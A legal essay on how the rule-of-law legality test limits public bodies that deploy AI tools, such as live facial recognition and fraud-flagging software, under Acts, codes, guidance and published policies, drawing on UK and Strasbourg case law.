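# How much discretion the rule of law leaves to organisations that use AI under codes of practice

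## The rule-of-law test and the organisations it applies to

Police forces in England may lawfully use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people the force wants to find. The power to use the cameras does not settle whose faces go on the list or where the cameras are used, so someone in the force has to decide. European human rights law accepts this discretion but requires published rules that limit it, so that the outcome does not depend on the inclinations of whichever officer decides. This requirement is part of the rule of law, the idea that officials act under rules and not as they please. Two English cases on facial recognition depended on whether the police had met this requirement. South Wales Police lost in 2020, and the Metropolitan Police, London's force, won in 2026.

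In the London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the challengers accepted that the police have the power to use the technology. The two judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), trace that power to the common law, which is law made by judges. Police officers owe the public a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and this duty gives them the power to use, keep and disclose images of people, as long as the use is reasonable. The power does not cover physically intrusive methods, so officers need a statute to take a fingerprint or a DNA swab. A camera that reads a face from a distance touches nobody, so the police can use one without a special Act.

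Before deploying live facial recognition, a police force compiles a watchlist of existing photographs of the people it is looking for. Software turns each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers that describes its features. On the street, a camera films the "zone of recognition", the area in which it can produce a reliable image of a face. The software makes a template of each face in the zone and compares it with those on the watchlist, giving each pair a similarity score. If the score exceeds a pre-set number, the system raises an alert, and specially trained officers look at the two images and judge whether the match is good enough to act on. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once, and the face stays blurred on the operator's screen. Under its policy, the Metropolitan Police normally deletes the video footage within 31 days and the watchlist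 within 24 hours.

The Metropolitan Police's web page *Live Facial Recognition* also describes a face-matching tool that an officer starts by choosing to photograph someone. In the live version, no officer chooses whom to scan. The software measures the face of everyone who walks through the zone, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police.

### Three questions in a fixed order

The rights at stake come from the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the United Kingdom and most of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules on complaints under it. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 11 protects peaceful assembly and association. Face matching in the street most directly affects privacy. It can also affect the rights in Articles 10 and 11, because people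 who expect the police to identify them at a demonstration may stay at home, a deterrent that lawyers call a chilling effect. Silkie Carlo, who directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch and was one of the two claimants in the London case, made this argument, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

None of the three rights is absolute. The second paragraph of each article lists purposes for which a state may limit the right, including public safety and the prevention of crime. Any limit must also rest on law and be "necessary in a democratic society". In English, the first of these conditions is worded "in accordance with the law" in Article 8 and "prescribed by law" in Articles 10 and 11. The French text of the Convention, which has equal authority, has one expression for both, and the two sides in the London case agreed that the phrases raised the same issue.

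A court first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. A police officer who merely photographs somebody in a public place has not. English judges have held that live facial recognition does interfere with private life, even though the software discards most of the data almost immediately, because it extracts biometric data that can identify the person. If there is an interference, the court applies the legality test, which asks whether the interference was in accordance with the law. The court considers proportionality only if the measure passes that test. It then asks whether the interference had one of the permitted aims and whether it was any greater than that aim required.

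Because the legality test comes first, a measure that fails it violates the right, even if the police can prove that the measure caught many burglars.

### What counts as good enough law

The legality test requires more than legal permission. The measure must have some basis in domestic law, such as the common law duty to prevent crime. It must also be accessible, meaning that the public body has published the rules and people can understand them. It must be foreseeable, meaning that people have an adequate indication of when and how the authorities may use the power. Finally, the rules must protect people against arbitrariness, which Holgate and Farbey, following the senior judge Lord Bingham, describe as decision-making based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

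The last two requirements overlap so much that judges often treat them together. In the UK Supreme Court's 2019 *Gallagher* judgment, Lord Sumption said that a power is not in accordance with the law if its limits depend in practice on the will of the people who apply it.

Accessibility and foreseeability go back to *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). In 1972 the newspaper planned to publish an article on whether Distillers, which had sold the drug thalidomide in Britain, had been negligent. Thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, and the families' claims against the company were unresolved. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ordered the paper not to publish because the article would prejudge a pending case and so amount to contempt of court. The paper argued that the law of contempt, which judges had made, was too uncertain to count as law. The Strasbourg court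 disagreed. It held that unwritten law can count if people can find out which rules apply to their case and can foresee, with legal advice if necessary, the likely consequences of what they do. The court did not require certainty, because it thought certainty unattainable and because very precise rules tend to be rigid.

That account of foreseeability suits rules about what people may do, such as what a newspaper may print, but it suits phone tapping badly. People cannot adjust their conduct to a tap they do not know about, and warning them would defeat its purpose. This problem arose in *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984). Malone brought the case after police who suspected him of receiving stolen goods intercepted one of his telephone conversations on a minister's warrant. The interception was lawful under English law, and the government argued that this should be the main consideration in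 cases of secret surveillance.

The Strasbourg court disagreed. It held that people need not be able to predict when the police will listen in, but the law must be clear enough for the public to know in what circumstances and on what conditions the police may do so. Officials followed detailed procedures, ministers had described them in public, and the number of warrants was fairly low, but English law still did not meet this standard. No one could be reasonably sure which parts of the system were legal rules and which the government could change as it liked.

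A second complaint in the same case is even closer to the position of an organisation with a new technology and no rules for it. The Post Office kept records of the numbers that some customers dialled, and sometimes gave these records to the police on request. The court found that, apart from the absence of a prohibition, there seemed to be no legal rules about the practice, and held that the interference was not in accordance with the law.

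Between 1979 and 1984, the emphasis moved from the citizen's conduct to the official's. The later emphasis fits live facial recognition better. Holgate and Farbey point out that the London scheme is not covert, because the police announce deployments and put up signs. The scheme also does not regulate anybody's behaviour. But a passer-by who sees the sign still cannot know who is on the watchlist that day. The law can indicate to that person the kinds of people the police may put on the watchlist and the kinds of places where they may use the technology.

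### Legality is not proportionality

The measures in the two Strasbourg cases failed at different stages. The order against *The Sunday Times* passed the legality test but failed the necessity test, by eleven votes to nine. The phone tapping in *Malone* failed the legality test, so the court saw no need to decide whether it was necessary, though it accepted that some law allowing interception might be.

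Suppose an Act of Parliament required every school to fingerprint every pupil and keep the prints for life. The rule would probably pass the legality test, because it would be public and clear and would give head teachers no choice about whom to fingerprint. It would almost certainly fail on proportionality, because storing a child's fingerprints for life goes far beyond what a school needs.

Suppose a council lets its fraud team use software to build profiles of benefit claimants from their social media, with no rule about whom the team may pick. The team uses it once, on a man against whom it already has strong evidence, and deletes everything two days later. Profiling him may well be proportionate, but it still fails the legality test because only the team's own judgement determined whom it profiled.

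*Gallagher* supports the first example. Lord Sumption reasoned there that a rule obliging officials to act in every case does not necessarily cause a legality problem, because it leaves them little to decide, though it may cause a proportionality problem. The two tests are still connected. In *Beghal*, an earlier Supreme Court case, Lord Hughes described legality as a prior test meant to ensure that interferences *can* be proportionate. If no rule limits whom officials may choose, a court has little to measure a particular choice against.

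The claimants in the London case challenged only the legality of the Metropolitan Police's policy. The force's win therefore establishes that its rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, but leaves open whether scanning large crowds to find a few wanted people is proportionate. The judges said explicitly that the merits of the technology were not their concern.

### Who has to pass the test

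The Convention binds states. Within the United Kingdom, section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act in a way that is incompatible with a Convention right. Police forces, councils and government departments are public authorities. The definition also covers courts, tribunals and any person "certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature", but excludes both Houses of Parliament.

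The words about public functions can bring a private company under section 6, but only for part of what it does. For example, a security firm might run a prison under a government contract and also guard supermarkets. Section 6 applies when the firm searches a prisoner, because it is exercising a public function, but not when it watches the supermarket door, because that act is private. The firm could therefore use the same face-matching software in both places but owe a duty under the Act only in the prison.

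A public authority does not breach section 6 if an Act of Parliament left it no choice but to act as it did. This exception is little help to a police force that uses facial recognition, because no Act requires it to. Section 6 therefore applies to the force's decision to use the technology.

An organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer, and the organisation that develops and supplies the system is the provider. The Metropolitan Police is a deployer of facial recognition, and so is a shop that uses it to watch for known shoplifters. The legality test applies to a deployer only if it is a public authority. A shop acting for its own purposes falls outside section 6, although data protection law and other rules still apply to it.

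Deployers take their instructions from several kinds of document besides Acts of Parliament. A statutory code is a code of practice issued under an Act, usually by a minister, and the Act usually states the code's legal effect. One example is the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Soft guidance is published advice or policy with no statutory basis of its own, such as a police force's policy on where to send its cameras or a voluntary framework that companies sign up to. A technical standard is a specification that experts write, normally in a standards body, for how to build, test or manage a product. It might set out how to measure the error rate of face-matching software.

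In South Wales, the rules on facial recognition came in layers: the Data Protection Act 2018, then the Surveillance Camera Code, then the force's own documents. The government now wants a more unified system. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the existing requirements as a "vast patchwork system" and promised a specific law, an independent watchdog and a new legal code of practice for the police, with a separate code for businesses. The Home Office's fuller consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), extends the planned framework to other public bodies.

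These plans are not yet law. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plans on 17 November, before the government had put the Police Reform Bill to Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), his first question about the missing detail was which safeguards would go into the Act and which the government would leave to the code.

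## Which documents count as law

The division between safeguards in the Act and safeguards in the code, which William Webster asked about, matters less to the legality test than it may seem. The test requires some basis in domestic law, but the rules that narrow a power can come from documents that rank well below an Act. In *Purdy*, a 2009 case about assisted suicide, Lord Hope held in the House of Lords that "law" in the Convention has its substantive meaning, not its formal one, according to the New Law Journal's law report, *Human rights—Assisted suicide—Prosecution policy* (2009). So judges look mainly at how far a document limits the officials who work under it, whoever wrote it.

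The documents differ in legal standing. Acts of Parliament rank highest, followed by regulations that ministers make under them, codes of practice issued under an Act, guidance from regulators, and a public body's own published policy. A body's unpublished instructions and voluntary pledges rank lowest.

### Acts and regulations

An Act has the force of law and anyone can read it, but it may still leave officials too much discretion. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows the police to process sensitive data, such as face templates, only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal treated the Act as an important part of the legal framework for facial recognition, but held that it was not enough on its own. Officers applying the necessity test still have to decide whom to search for.

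Regulations can fail for the same reason. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights considered 64 letters that English prison authorities had stopped or delayed in the 1970s. Under the Prison Act 1952, the Home Secretary made rules for prisons, which took effect unless Parliament objected. Rule 33(3) allowed a governor to stop a letter if its contents were "objectionable" or if it was too long. The authorities used this rule to stop three letters from the prisoner Gary Cooper to his relatives, and gave no official explanation. The government did not dispute that Cooper could not have foreseen this, and the court held that the interference was not in accordance with the law.

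Rule 34(8) barred prisoners from writing to anyone except relatives and friends unless the Home Secretary gave leave. The court held that stopping letters to strangers was in accordance with the law because anyone who read the rule could see the restriction. The ban still breached Article 8 because it was unnecessary, which the government did not contest. Ministers amended the rule two months after the judgment, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

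### Codes and guidance with an Act behind them

The leading English statement on lower-ranking documents is in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Catt) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2015). John Catt went to demonstrations by Smash EDO, a group campaigning against a defence contractor. Some of its members were violent, but he was not. A police database on "domestic extremism" held 107 reports that mentioned him, mostly in passing. Catt argued that keeping this information breached his right to private life.

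The Data Protection Act 1998 governed the database, along with a code of practice on police information, issued by the Home Secretary under the Police Act 1996, and guidance that accompanied the code. The code limited use of the information to police purposes, restricted sharing between forces and required the police to review records for deletion at set intervals. All these documents were public, as the UK Police Law Blog notes, but the police did not acknowledge that the database existed until Catt went to court.

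Lord Sumption held that this was enough. The rules need not be statutory, he said, as long as they "operate within a framework of law" and can be effectively enforced. The 1998 Act met both conditions, because its principles applied directly to police records, and the Information Commissioner and the courts could enforce them against the police. In line with *Sunday Times*, he added that people must be able to predict reasonably well how officials will apply the rules, but the rules need not answer every question in advance.

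Catt lost in London by four votes to one, with the dissent turning on proportionality, and then won on proportionality in Strasbourg in 2019. The Strasbourg judges did not decide whether the police had acted in accordance with the law, but they were uneasy about it. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Privacy and the peace protestor* (2019), they noted that police bodies defined "domestic extremism" differently, which made the legal basis for collecting the data ambiguous. Lord Sumption's conditions remain good law in England, and both sides accepted them in the Court of Appeal in 2020. It is more doubtful whether the rules in Catt's own case met them.

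*Purdy* shows that a code can be public and enforceable and still leave people unsure how it will be applied. Debbie Purdy had multiple sclerosis and expected her life to become unbearable. She wanted to be able to end it in a country that allowed assisted suicide, and her husband was ready to help her make the journey. But helping someone to commit suicide was a crime in England, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, and could be prosecuted only with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service. Purdy asked what would influence his decision, and he declined to say.

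The Director had a code for prosecutors, which an Act of 1985 required him to issue. It covered all crimes, and Lord Hope accepted that it would normally make decisions predictable enough. But it offered almost no guidance in a case like Purdy's, because it left out the factors that mattered. NZ Criminal Law's *On being informed about decisions to prosecute* (2009) quotes Lord Hope's examples of these factors, including whether the helper stood to gain from the death and whether the helper had an improper motive. The House of Lords ordered the Director to publish a policy for this offence and left its content to him.

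In its 2014 *Nicklinson* judgment, the UK Supreme Court considered the policy that the Director had published in response to *Purdy*. Lord Neuberger explained that *Purdy* depended on an unusual combination of features: the helper assists an act that is not itself a crime, the supposed victim asks for the help, the helper acts reluctantly and out of compassion, and enforcing the law interferes with the victim's own rights. Courts will not order a special policy every time a general code is vague, but the reason the code failed in *Purdy* applies more widely. A general code on data or cameras may work well for familiar uses but contain nothing on the choices a deployer must make about a new AI system.

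Statutory guidance failed too, in *Christian Institute v Lord Advocate* (2016). The Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 provided for every child in Scotland to have a "named person", usually a health visitor or senior teacher, who would look out for the child's wellbeing. Public bodies had to give the named person any information likely to be relevant to that job. The Christian Institute, a charity, challenged the scheme with other groups and some parents, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the information-sharing rules were not in accordance with the law.

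The judges were willing to consider guidance as well as legislation, but the Scottish ministers' draft guidance did not cure the scheme's two faults. One was that the people who had to apply the rules could hardly find out what the rules were. The 2014 Act did not permit a disclosure that other legislation prohibited, while the Data Protection Act 1998 relaxed some of its prohibitions if other legislation required the disclosure. A teacher or nurse trying to work out which Act took priority was therefore referred from each Act to the other.

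The judges worried more about the other fault, the lack of safeguards that would let a court examine whether a disclosure was proportionate. Professionals had to seek the child's views only as far as was reasonably practicable, and they did not have to tell the parents that they were sharing information. Public bodies could therefore pass on confidential facts about a teenager's pregnancy or contraception without the girl or her parents knowing, even with no good reason for keeping it from them, which would leave them unable to challenge the disclosure.

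Courts have paid less attention to guidance from regulators. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered guidance on facial recognition from the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw the statutory code on cameras. The judges did not object to the guidance's status, but they criticised it for not requiring police policies to settle who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. This is weak authority, but it is consistent with *Catt*, where administrative guidance formed part of the framework that Lord Sumption approved.

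### A public body's own policies and instructions

A public body can also write some of the law that limits it. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that a police force's local policies can count as law, provided the force publishes them, even if they don't apply nationally. It cited *Munjaz v United Kingdom*, a Strasbourg case about the seclusion (isolation from others) of a patient at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The Strasbourg court found that Ashworth's own policy indicated the extent of the hospital's discretion clearly enough to protect the patient against arbitrary treatment.

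A published policy must also contain requirements, because a description of how a system works does not stop anyone from changing its settings. The South Wales system automatically deleted the data of passers-by who matched nobody on the watchlist, and the force's documents described this. The judges said they hoped the police would make such deletion a clear requirement instead of only describing it.

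In *Silver*, the Strasbourg court was prepared to take unpublished orders to prison governors into account in judging foreseeability, but only to the limited extent that prisoners knew what was in them. Besides making the Prison Rules, the Home Secretary sent governors Standing Orders and Circular Instructions, which they normally had to follow. Members of Parliament could consult these documents but prisoners could not, although cards in the cells gave them some information. Everyone agreed that the orders lacked the force of law. The prisons screened about ten million items of mail a year, so no law could cover every case, and orders that governors had to follow at least made their decisions more regular.

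Two of the letters show how much depended on prisoners' knowledge. Under the orders, prisoners could not complain to a Member of Parliament about their treatment until they had raised the complaint inside the prison. The Prison Rules did not mention this restriction, and the government conceded that prisoners could not have foreseen it when the authorities stopped 14 letters on this ground. But in November 1975 the authorities issued a notice explaining it to prisoners, and soon afterwards Desmond Carne wrote two more such letters. The court held that stopping these two was in accordance with the law. The restriction had no more legal force than before, but prisoners now knew about it. (Carne still won, because the restriction was unnecessary.)

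Canadian judges distinguish more firmly between documents that count as law and those that don't. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms also requires limits on rights to be "prescribed by law", and in *Greater Vancouver Transportation Authority v Canadian Federation of Students* (2009) the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether bus advertising policies met that requirement. Two transit authorities in British Columbia accepted commercial advertisements but refused political ones. They turned away a students' federation that wanted to encourage young people to vote and a teachers' union that wanted to criticise conditions in the province's schools.

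Justice Deschamps, writing for the majority, held that a policy counts as law if the body had the power to make it, if it sets a binding standard of general application, and if it is accessible and precise enough. Internal guidelines that only help officials interpret or administer a statute do not count. The bus advertising policies were law because the authorities made them under statutory powers and applied them to every advertiser. The authorities still lost because they could not justify such a wide ban on political speech.

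Under the Canadian test, a document either is law or is not. The Strasbourg court treats the question more as one of degree and gives a document weight according to how predictable it makes decisions. Carne's notice would probably not have been law in Canada, because it only informed prisoners of a practice. The European approach therefore helps a police force that relies on several modest documents, none of which would be law alone. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, because the force cannot know in advance how much weight a court will give each document.

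### Voluntary pledges

A voluntary pledge is a promise that an organisation can drop without breaking any rule. It does not meet Lord Sumption's conditions, because it operates outside any framework of law and nobody can enforce it. *Malone*, the phone-tapping case, supports this conclusion, since ministers' public descriptions of their procedures did not satisfy the Strasbourg court.

In his dissent in *Beghal*, Lord Kerr wrote that a power without enough legal constraints does not become legal just because officials "exercise self-restraint". In 2020 the Court of Appeal declined to judge a power, as he had, by what officials might do with it in future, but it did not suggest that self-restraint could replace rules.

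A public body can, however, make a pledge count by including it in its published policy. Suppose a police force signs a software supplier's charter that rules out face scanning outside hospitals. The charter itself does not count towards the legality test. If the force puts the same exclusion into its published policy, a court can take it into account, because English courts expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to.

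### Whether a body can be limited by rules it writes itself

The prisoners in *Silver* argued that the conditions for stopping letters should be in the law itself. The court rejected this, but the objection behind it is serious. If a police force writes the policy on facial recognition, it decides how much freedom its own officers will have. It can also loosen the limits when they become inconvenient, so they look more like good intentions than law.

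The usual reply is that publication limits discretion, and so does judicial review, in which judges examine whether a public body has acted lawfully. In *Nicklinson*, Lord Neuberger said that a prosecution policy is published so that everyone can know what it is and see whether prosecutors apply it consistently. Once a policy is public, officers who ignore it have to explain why.

Complaining to the authority that wrote the rules works well against an official who breaks them, but less well if the rules themselves are the problem. In *Silver*, the Strasbourg court thought a prisoner could usefully complain to the Home Secretary that a governor had misapplied an order. But if the prisoner complained that the order itself was invalid, the court thought the Home Secretary, who had written it, would be "judge in his own cause". English judges at the time could intervene if officials acted arbitrarily,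 in bad faith, for an improper motive or beyond their powers, but they could not test an order directly against the Convention.

The Human Rights Act 1998 changed that, so the reply is much stronger now than in 1983. A court can reject a body's policy if it fails the legality test, as the Court of Appeal did with the South Wales documents. It can also order an official to write a policy where none exists, as in *Purdy*. A police force may rewrite its rules, but the new version has to pass the same test.

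Judicial review still depends on somebody bringing a case, and people cannot challenge what they do not know about. In 2020 the Court of Appeal answered that South Wales Police had done all it reasonably could to publicise its cameras, but it also thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people whose faces were scanned did not know they had been. Publishing the policy helps somewhat, because campaigners can read it even if passers-by do not.

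The other weakness is that judges will not write the rules. Lord Neuberger distinguished requiring the Director to publish a policy from dictating its content, and the Court of Appeal took the same view of police policies. A force whose policy is clear enough can therefore choose a broad or narrow watchlist, subject to proportionality. The reply answers the charge that self-written rules leave officers free to do as they like, but not the complaint that elected lawmakers should be making the choice. That complaint is the reason German and EU law reserve some decisions for legislation.

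The table sets out the position for each kind of document.

| Document | Does it help to satisfy the legality test? | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Parliament | Yes, and it can supply the basis in domestic law | It indicates how far officials' discretion extends, or lower-ranking rules do so. People can work out what it requires (*Christian Institute*). |
| Regulations | Yes, in the same way | The wording is specific enough. A power to stop "objectionable" letters, used without explanation, was not (*Silver*). |
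| Statutory code | Yes | It operates within a framework of law, with effective enforcement (*Catt*), and covers the factors that matter to the decision (*Purdy*). |
| Statutory or regulator's guidance | Yes, alongside legislation | It is public and deals with the point in dispute. Weak guidance cannot rescue a confusing Act or make up for missing safeguards (*Christian Institute*). |
| A body's own published policy | Yes | It sets requirements and does not merely describe practice. In Canada it must also be binding, of general application and made under a legal power (*Greater Vancouver*). |
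| Unpublished instruction | Only to a limited extent | The people affected know enough about its contents (*Silver*). |
| Voluntary pledge | Not by itself | A public body adopts its terms in published rules that a court can enforce. |

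## How far a code or policy binds the organisation using it

Suppose a council uses software to flag possible benefit fraud, and its published policy requires an official to review every flag before the council stops anyone's payments. When flags pile up and two reviewers are off sick, staff stop payments to 300 people without any review. The policy can help to satisfy the legality test because it is published and sets a requirement. But it did not legally constrain the staff unless the law attaches some consequence to ignoring it.

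A code or policy has consequences in English law that vary with the kind of document and with what the organisation did. They are mildest where the organisation only has a duty to consider the code.

### A duty to consider the code

Under section 33 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, a "relevant authority" must have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code when it carries out functions that the code covers. This means the authority must take the code into account but may depart from it for good reason. According to the official notes to the Act, the duty applies to bodies that operate cameras or intend to, so a police force has to consider the code before it switches a system on.

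The relevant authorities include local councils, police and crime commissioners and the chief officers of police forces in England and Wales. Ministers can add others if both Houses of Parliament approve, and in 2013 they added several, including the Ministry of Defence Police. The Act's own list leaves out NHS hospitals, government departments and private companies. A department store could therefore use the same cameras as the police and ignore the code without breaching section 33.

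Failing to follow the code does not by itself expose anyone to criminal or civil proceedings. But if somebody brings a case on other grounds, such as a privacy claim under the Human Rights Act, the code is admissible as evidence, and the court may take into account that a relevant authority failed to have regard to it.

Section 33 excuses an authority for not following the code, but not for failing to consider it. A chief constable who has never opened the code has broken a statutory duty, and a court can declare this in a judicial review. A chief constable who reads it, rejects one recommendation and records a sensible reason has not broken that duty, even if both forces treat passers-by identically.

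The council's fraud software uses no cameras, so section 33 does not apply to it. If ministers had issued a similar code recommending human review of automated decisions, managers who dropped the reviews without considering the code would have breached the duty. If they had discussed the code that Monday and written down why they could not follow it, they might well have complied, but the 300 people would be no better off.

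### Departing from a code for good reason

The House of Lords considered how good a reason for departing from a code must be in *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005). The case was the English stage of the dispute about seclusion at Ashworth, the high-security psychiatric hospital. A national code of practice, issued by the Health Secretary under the Mental Health Act 1983, required a doctor to review the need for seclusion every four hours, or 42 times a week. Ashworth's own policy provided for four medical reviews on the first day, two a day for the rest of the first week, and three a week after that. Two nurses still reviewed the seclusion every two hours, and a group chaired by the medical director monitored long seclusions.

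Colonel Munjaz, a patient whom the hospital had once secluded for 18 days, argued that its policy was unlawful because it departed from the code. The judges who first heard his case and a similar one thought a hospital could depart from the code unless its decision was unreasonable, a standard that English courts set very low, according to *Judicial recognition of the status of the Code of Practice*, a note on the case. The Court of Appeal gave the code more weight and declared Ashworth's policy unlawful.

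The House of Lords took a position between the two. Lord Bingham held that the code was guidance, not instruction, but that a hospital should consider it with great care and depart from it only for cogent reasons, which a court should scrutinise. The 1983 Act described the code only as guidance for doctors, managers and staff, so the stricter standard came from the judges.

Ashworth met that standard, according to LAG's *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust [2005] UKHL 58*. The hospital had explained in its policy that the code covered a wide range of mental health services and did not specifically consider high-security hospitals. Lords Steyn and Brown dissented. Lord Steyn feared a free-for-all in which every hospital chose its own safeguards. His objection has some force, because a code does little to limit a hospital that can cut a patient's medical reviews from 42 a week to three.

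Munjaz lost again in Strasbourg in 2012. The court found Ashworth's own policy clear enough, although it departed from the national code. A patient who read the policy could find out how often a doctor would come. A public body can therefore reject part of a national code and still pass the legality test, if it publishes its own rules to replace that part.

The council is in a much weaker position than Ashworth. The hospital's reasons concerned the kind of patient it treated, and it wrote them down in advance together with other safeguards. The council's reason is a backlog, and it put nothing in place of the missing review. Even so, judges might be less strict about a code on software or cameras than they were about one that protects patients locked alone in a room.

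### Following one's own published policy

The council's own policy binds it more firmly than a duty to have regard to a code would. The leading case is *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), about foreign prisoners whom the Home Office detained after their sentences ended while it arranged to deport them. The department's published policy had contained a presumption in favour of release since at least 1991. In April 2006 the public learned that prisons had released 1,013 foreign prisoners before anyone had considered whether to deport them. The Home Secretary then adopted a secret policy of detaining almost all foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences. Between December 2006 and July 2008, the department released 15 of these prisoners.

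The government's barrister in the UK Supreme Court did not dispute the main legal principles. Officials must follow a published policy unless they have good reason not to, and they cannot apply a secret policy that contradicts it. They must also publish any policy that will guide their decisions about people who have a right to put their side of the case. The Court of Appeal had treated publication as only good administrative practice. Lord Dyson held that this was wrong under both the common law and the Convention.

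11KBW's *Principles and policies* explains that the duty to publish covers what affected people need to know to make informed representations before officials decide. The council would probably not have to publish its software's source code, but benefit claimants would need to know that a flag can stop their payments and roughly what triggers a flag.

People can rely on a policy even if they did not know it existed. In *Mandalia*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2015, a student from India applied to extend his visa. He had to show that he had held £5,400 for 28 consecutive days, but his bank statement covered only 22. The Home Office had instructed its caseworkers to ask for missing statements, but the caseworker refused the application without asking. The court held the refusal unlawful because officials had not followed the instructions, even though the student had not known about them.

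*Kambadzi*, another Supreme Court case from 2011, is even more similar to the council's missing reviews. The Home Office had undertaken to review each foreign prisoner's detention at regular intervals, but it missed many of Kambadzi's reviews. The court held, by three votes to two, that this made his detention unlawful. Knights (2011), in *Case Comment*, thought the decision removed any doubt about the principle in *Lumba*, which some government lawyers had been trying to read narrowly.

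On these authorities, the council acted unlawfully when it stopped the 300 payments. Pressure of work might sometimes be a good reason to depart from a policy, but here the council could easily have left the flags in the queue and kept paying people until somebody had time to check them.

Claimants may still get little or nothing. Lumba and his fellow claimant each received £1, because the Home Office would have detained them even if it had acted lawfully, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains. In a judicial review, judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake. So the people with the best prospects are those the software wrongly flagged and a reviewer would have cleared. If the software is usually right, most of the 300 may get nothing from the court, even though the council broke its own rule in every case.

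### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

A public body can also break the law by following its policy too rigidly. The classic case is *British Oxygen* (1971). The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each and applied for government investment grants towards them. The Board of Trade had a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with a great many applications will develop a policy so precise that it looks like a rule, but said it must not refuse to listen to somebody who has something new to say.

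The Home Office's secret detention policy also failed on this ground, because it allowed exceptions only for compassionate reasons and officials made very few of them. But a policy can lawfully set a firm starting point. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011), the court held unanimously that the Home Secretary could have a policy on what she would normally do, provided she respected the other legal limits on detention.

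A policy has to be firm enough for people to predict what officials will do, but flexible enough to allow for unusual cases. The word "normally" can achieve both if officials depart from the policy only in such cases and give reasons when they do. A policy with "normally" or "where appropriate" in every paragraph easily meets Lord Reid's requirement of flexibility but does little to prevent arbitrary decisions.

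The council cannot use this flexibility to excuse skipping reviews in a busy week. The rule against rigidity exists so that officials will consider each person's circumstances. An official who restored a payment early because the claimant faced eviction, before the policy's paperwork was complete, would be using the flexibility properly. When the council skips the review for 300 people at once, it considers nobody's circumstances. It also makes its decisions more rigid, because software with a fixed threshold cannot take account of a fact outside its data. If someone rings to explain that the software has confused her with another tenant of the same name, and the staff tell her that flagged payments stay stopped, the council has also broken the rule in *British Oxygen*.

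### When the guidance itself is unlawful

Staff can follow a policy faithfully and still act unlawfully if the policy misdirects them. In *A* (2021), the Supreme Court set out when guidance is unlawful. A man convicted of child sex offences challenged Home Office guidance on when the police should tell a parent or carer about such an offender's record. He argued that it did not make clear enough that officers should usually ask for the offender's views before disclosing it.

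The court rejected his challenge. It held that guidance is unlawful if it directs people to do something the law forbids, or misstates the law in a way that will lead them to break it. An omission can be enough if the author had a duty to give accurate legal advice, or presented the guidance as a full account of the law. Otherwise guidance may be incomplete, and it is not unlawful merely because somebody could follow it and still make an unlawful decision.

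If the council's policy told staff that a flag is proof of fraud, a court could strike that part down without waiting to see how staff applied it. If the policy failed to explain what to do when reviewers are ill, it would survive a challenge based on *A*, but the omission could still matter under the legality test. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 largely because of what the force's documents left open. That ruling did not depend on any of the documents telling officers to break the law.

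### What a deployer can change overnight

The following Monday, the council could publish a new policy under which staff review one flag in ten. From then on, leaving the other nine unreviewed would not breach the policy. The Home Office similarly changed its detention policy twice without needing a vote in Parliament. On 9 September 2008 it replaced the presumption of release with a presumption of detention, and on 22 January 2009, after a judge had ruled against it, it changed the policy back.

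A statutory code changes more slowly and more publicly than an organisation's own policy. According to the Home Office's *Update to surveillance camera code*, ministers laid the current version before Parliament on 16 November 2021, and it took effect on 12 January 2022. A police force can change the settings that its own policy controls, such as the score that triggers an alert, without any such procedure.

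A police force can also decide for itself to use live facial recognition more widely. In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). This followed a six-month trial in Croydon, in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. Big Brother Watch asked the force to stop until Parliament had legislated, but no rule required the force to wait.

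The council's rewritten policy could not justify the 300 decisions already taken, and the council would have to publish it before relying on it. Data protection law would still give people a right to ask for human intervention in a significant decision that software had made alone. The new policy would also have to pass the legality test, and a court would want to know how staff chose the one flag in ten. The council could still lower the standard it set itself, if it did so openly and the new rules were clear.

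### What regulators found when they checked

These duties help little if nobody discovers the breach. The Home Office applied its secret detention policy for about two years before disclosing it, in May 2008, to a judge who had already decided another detainee's case. The people whose payments the council stopped would have no way of knowing that nobody had looked at their flags. A regulator can ask for the records without waiting for a claimant.

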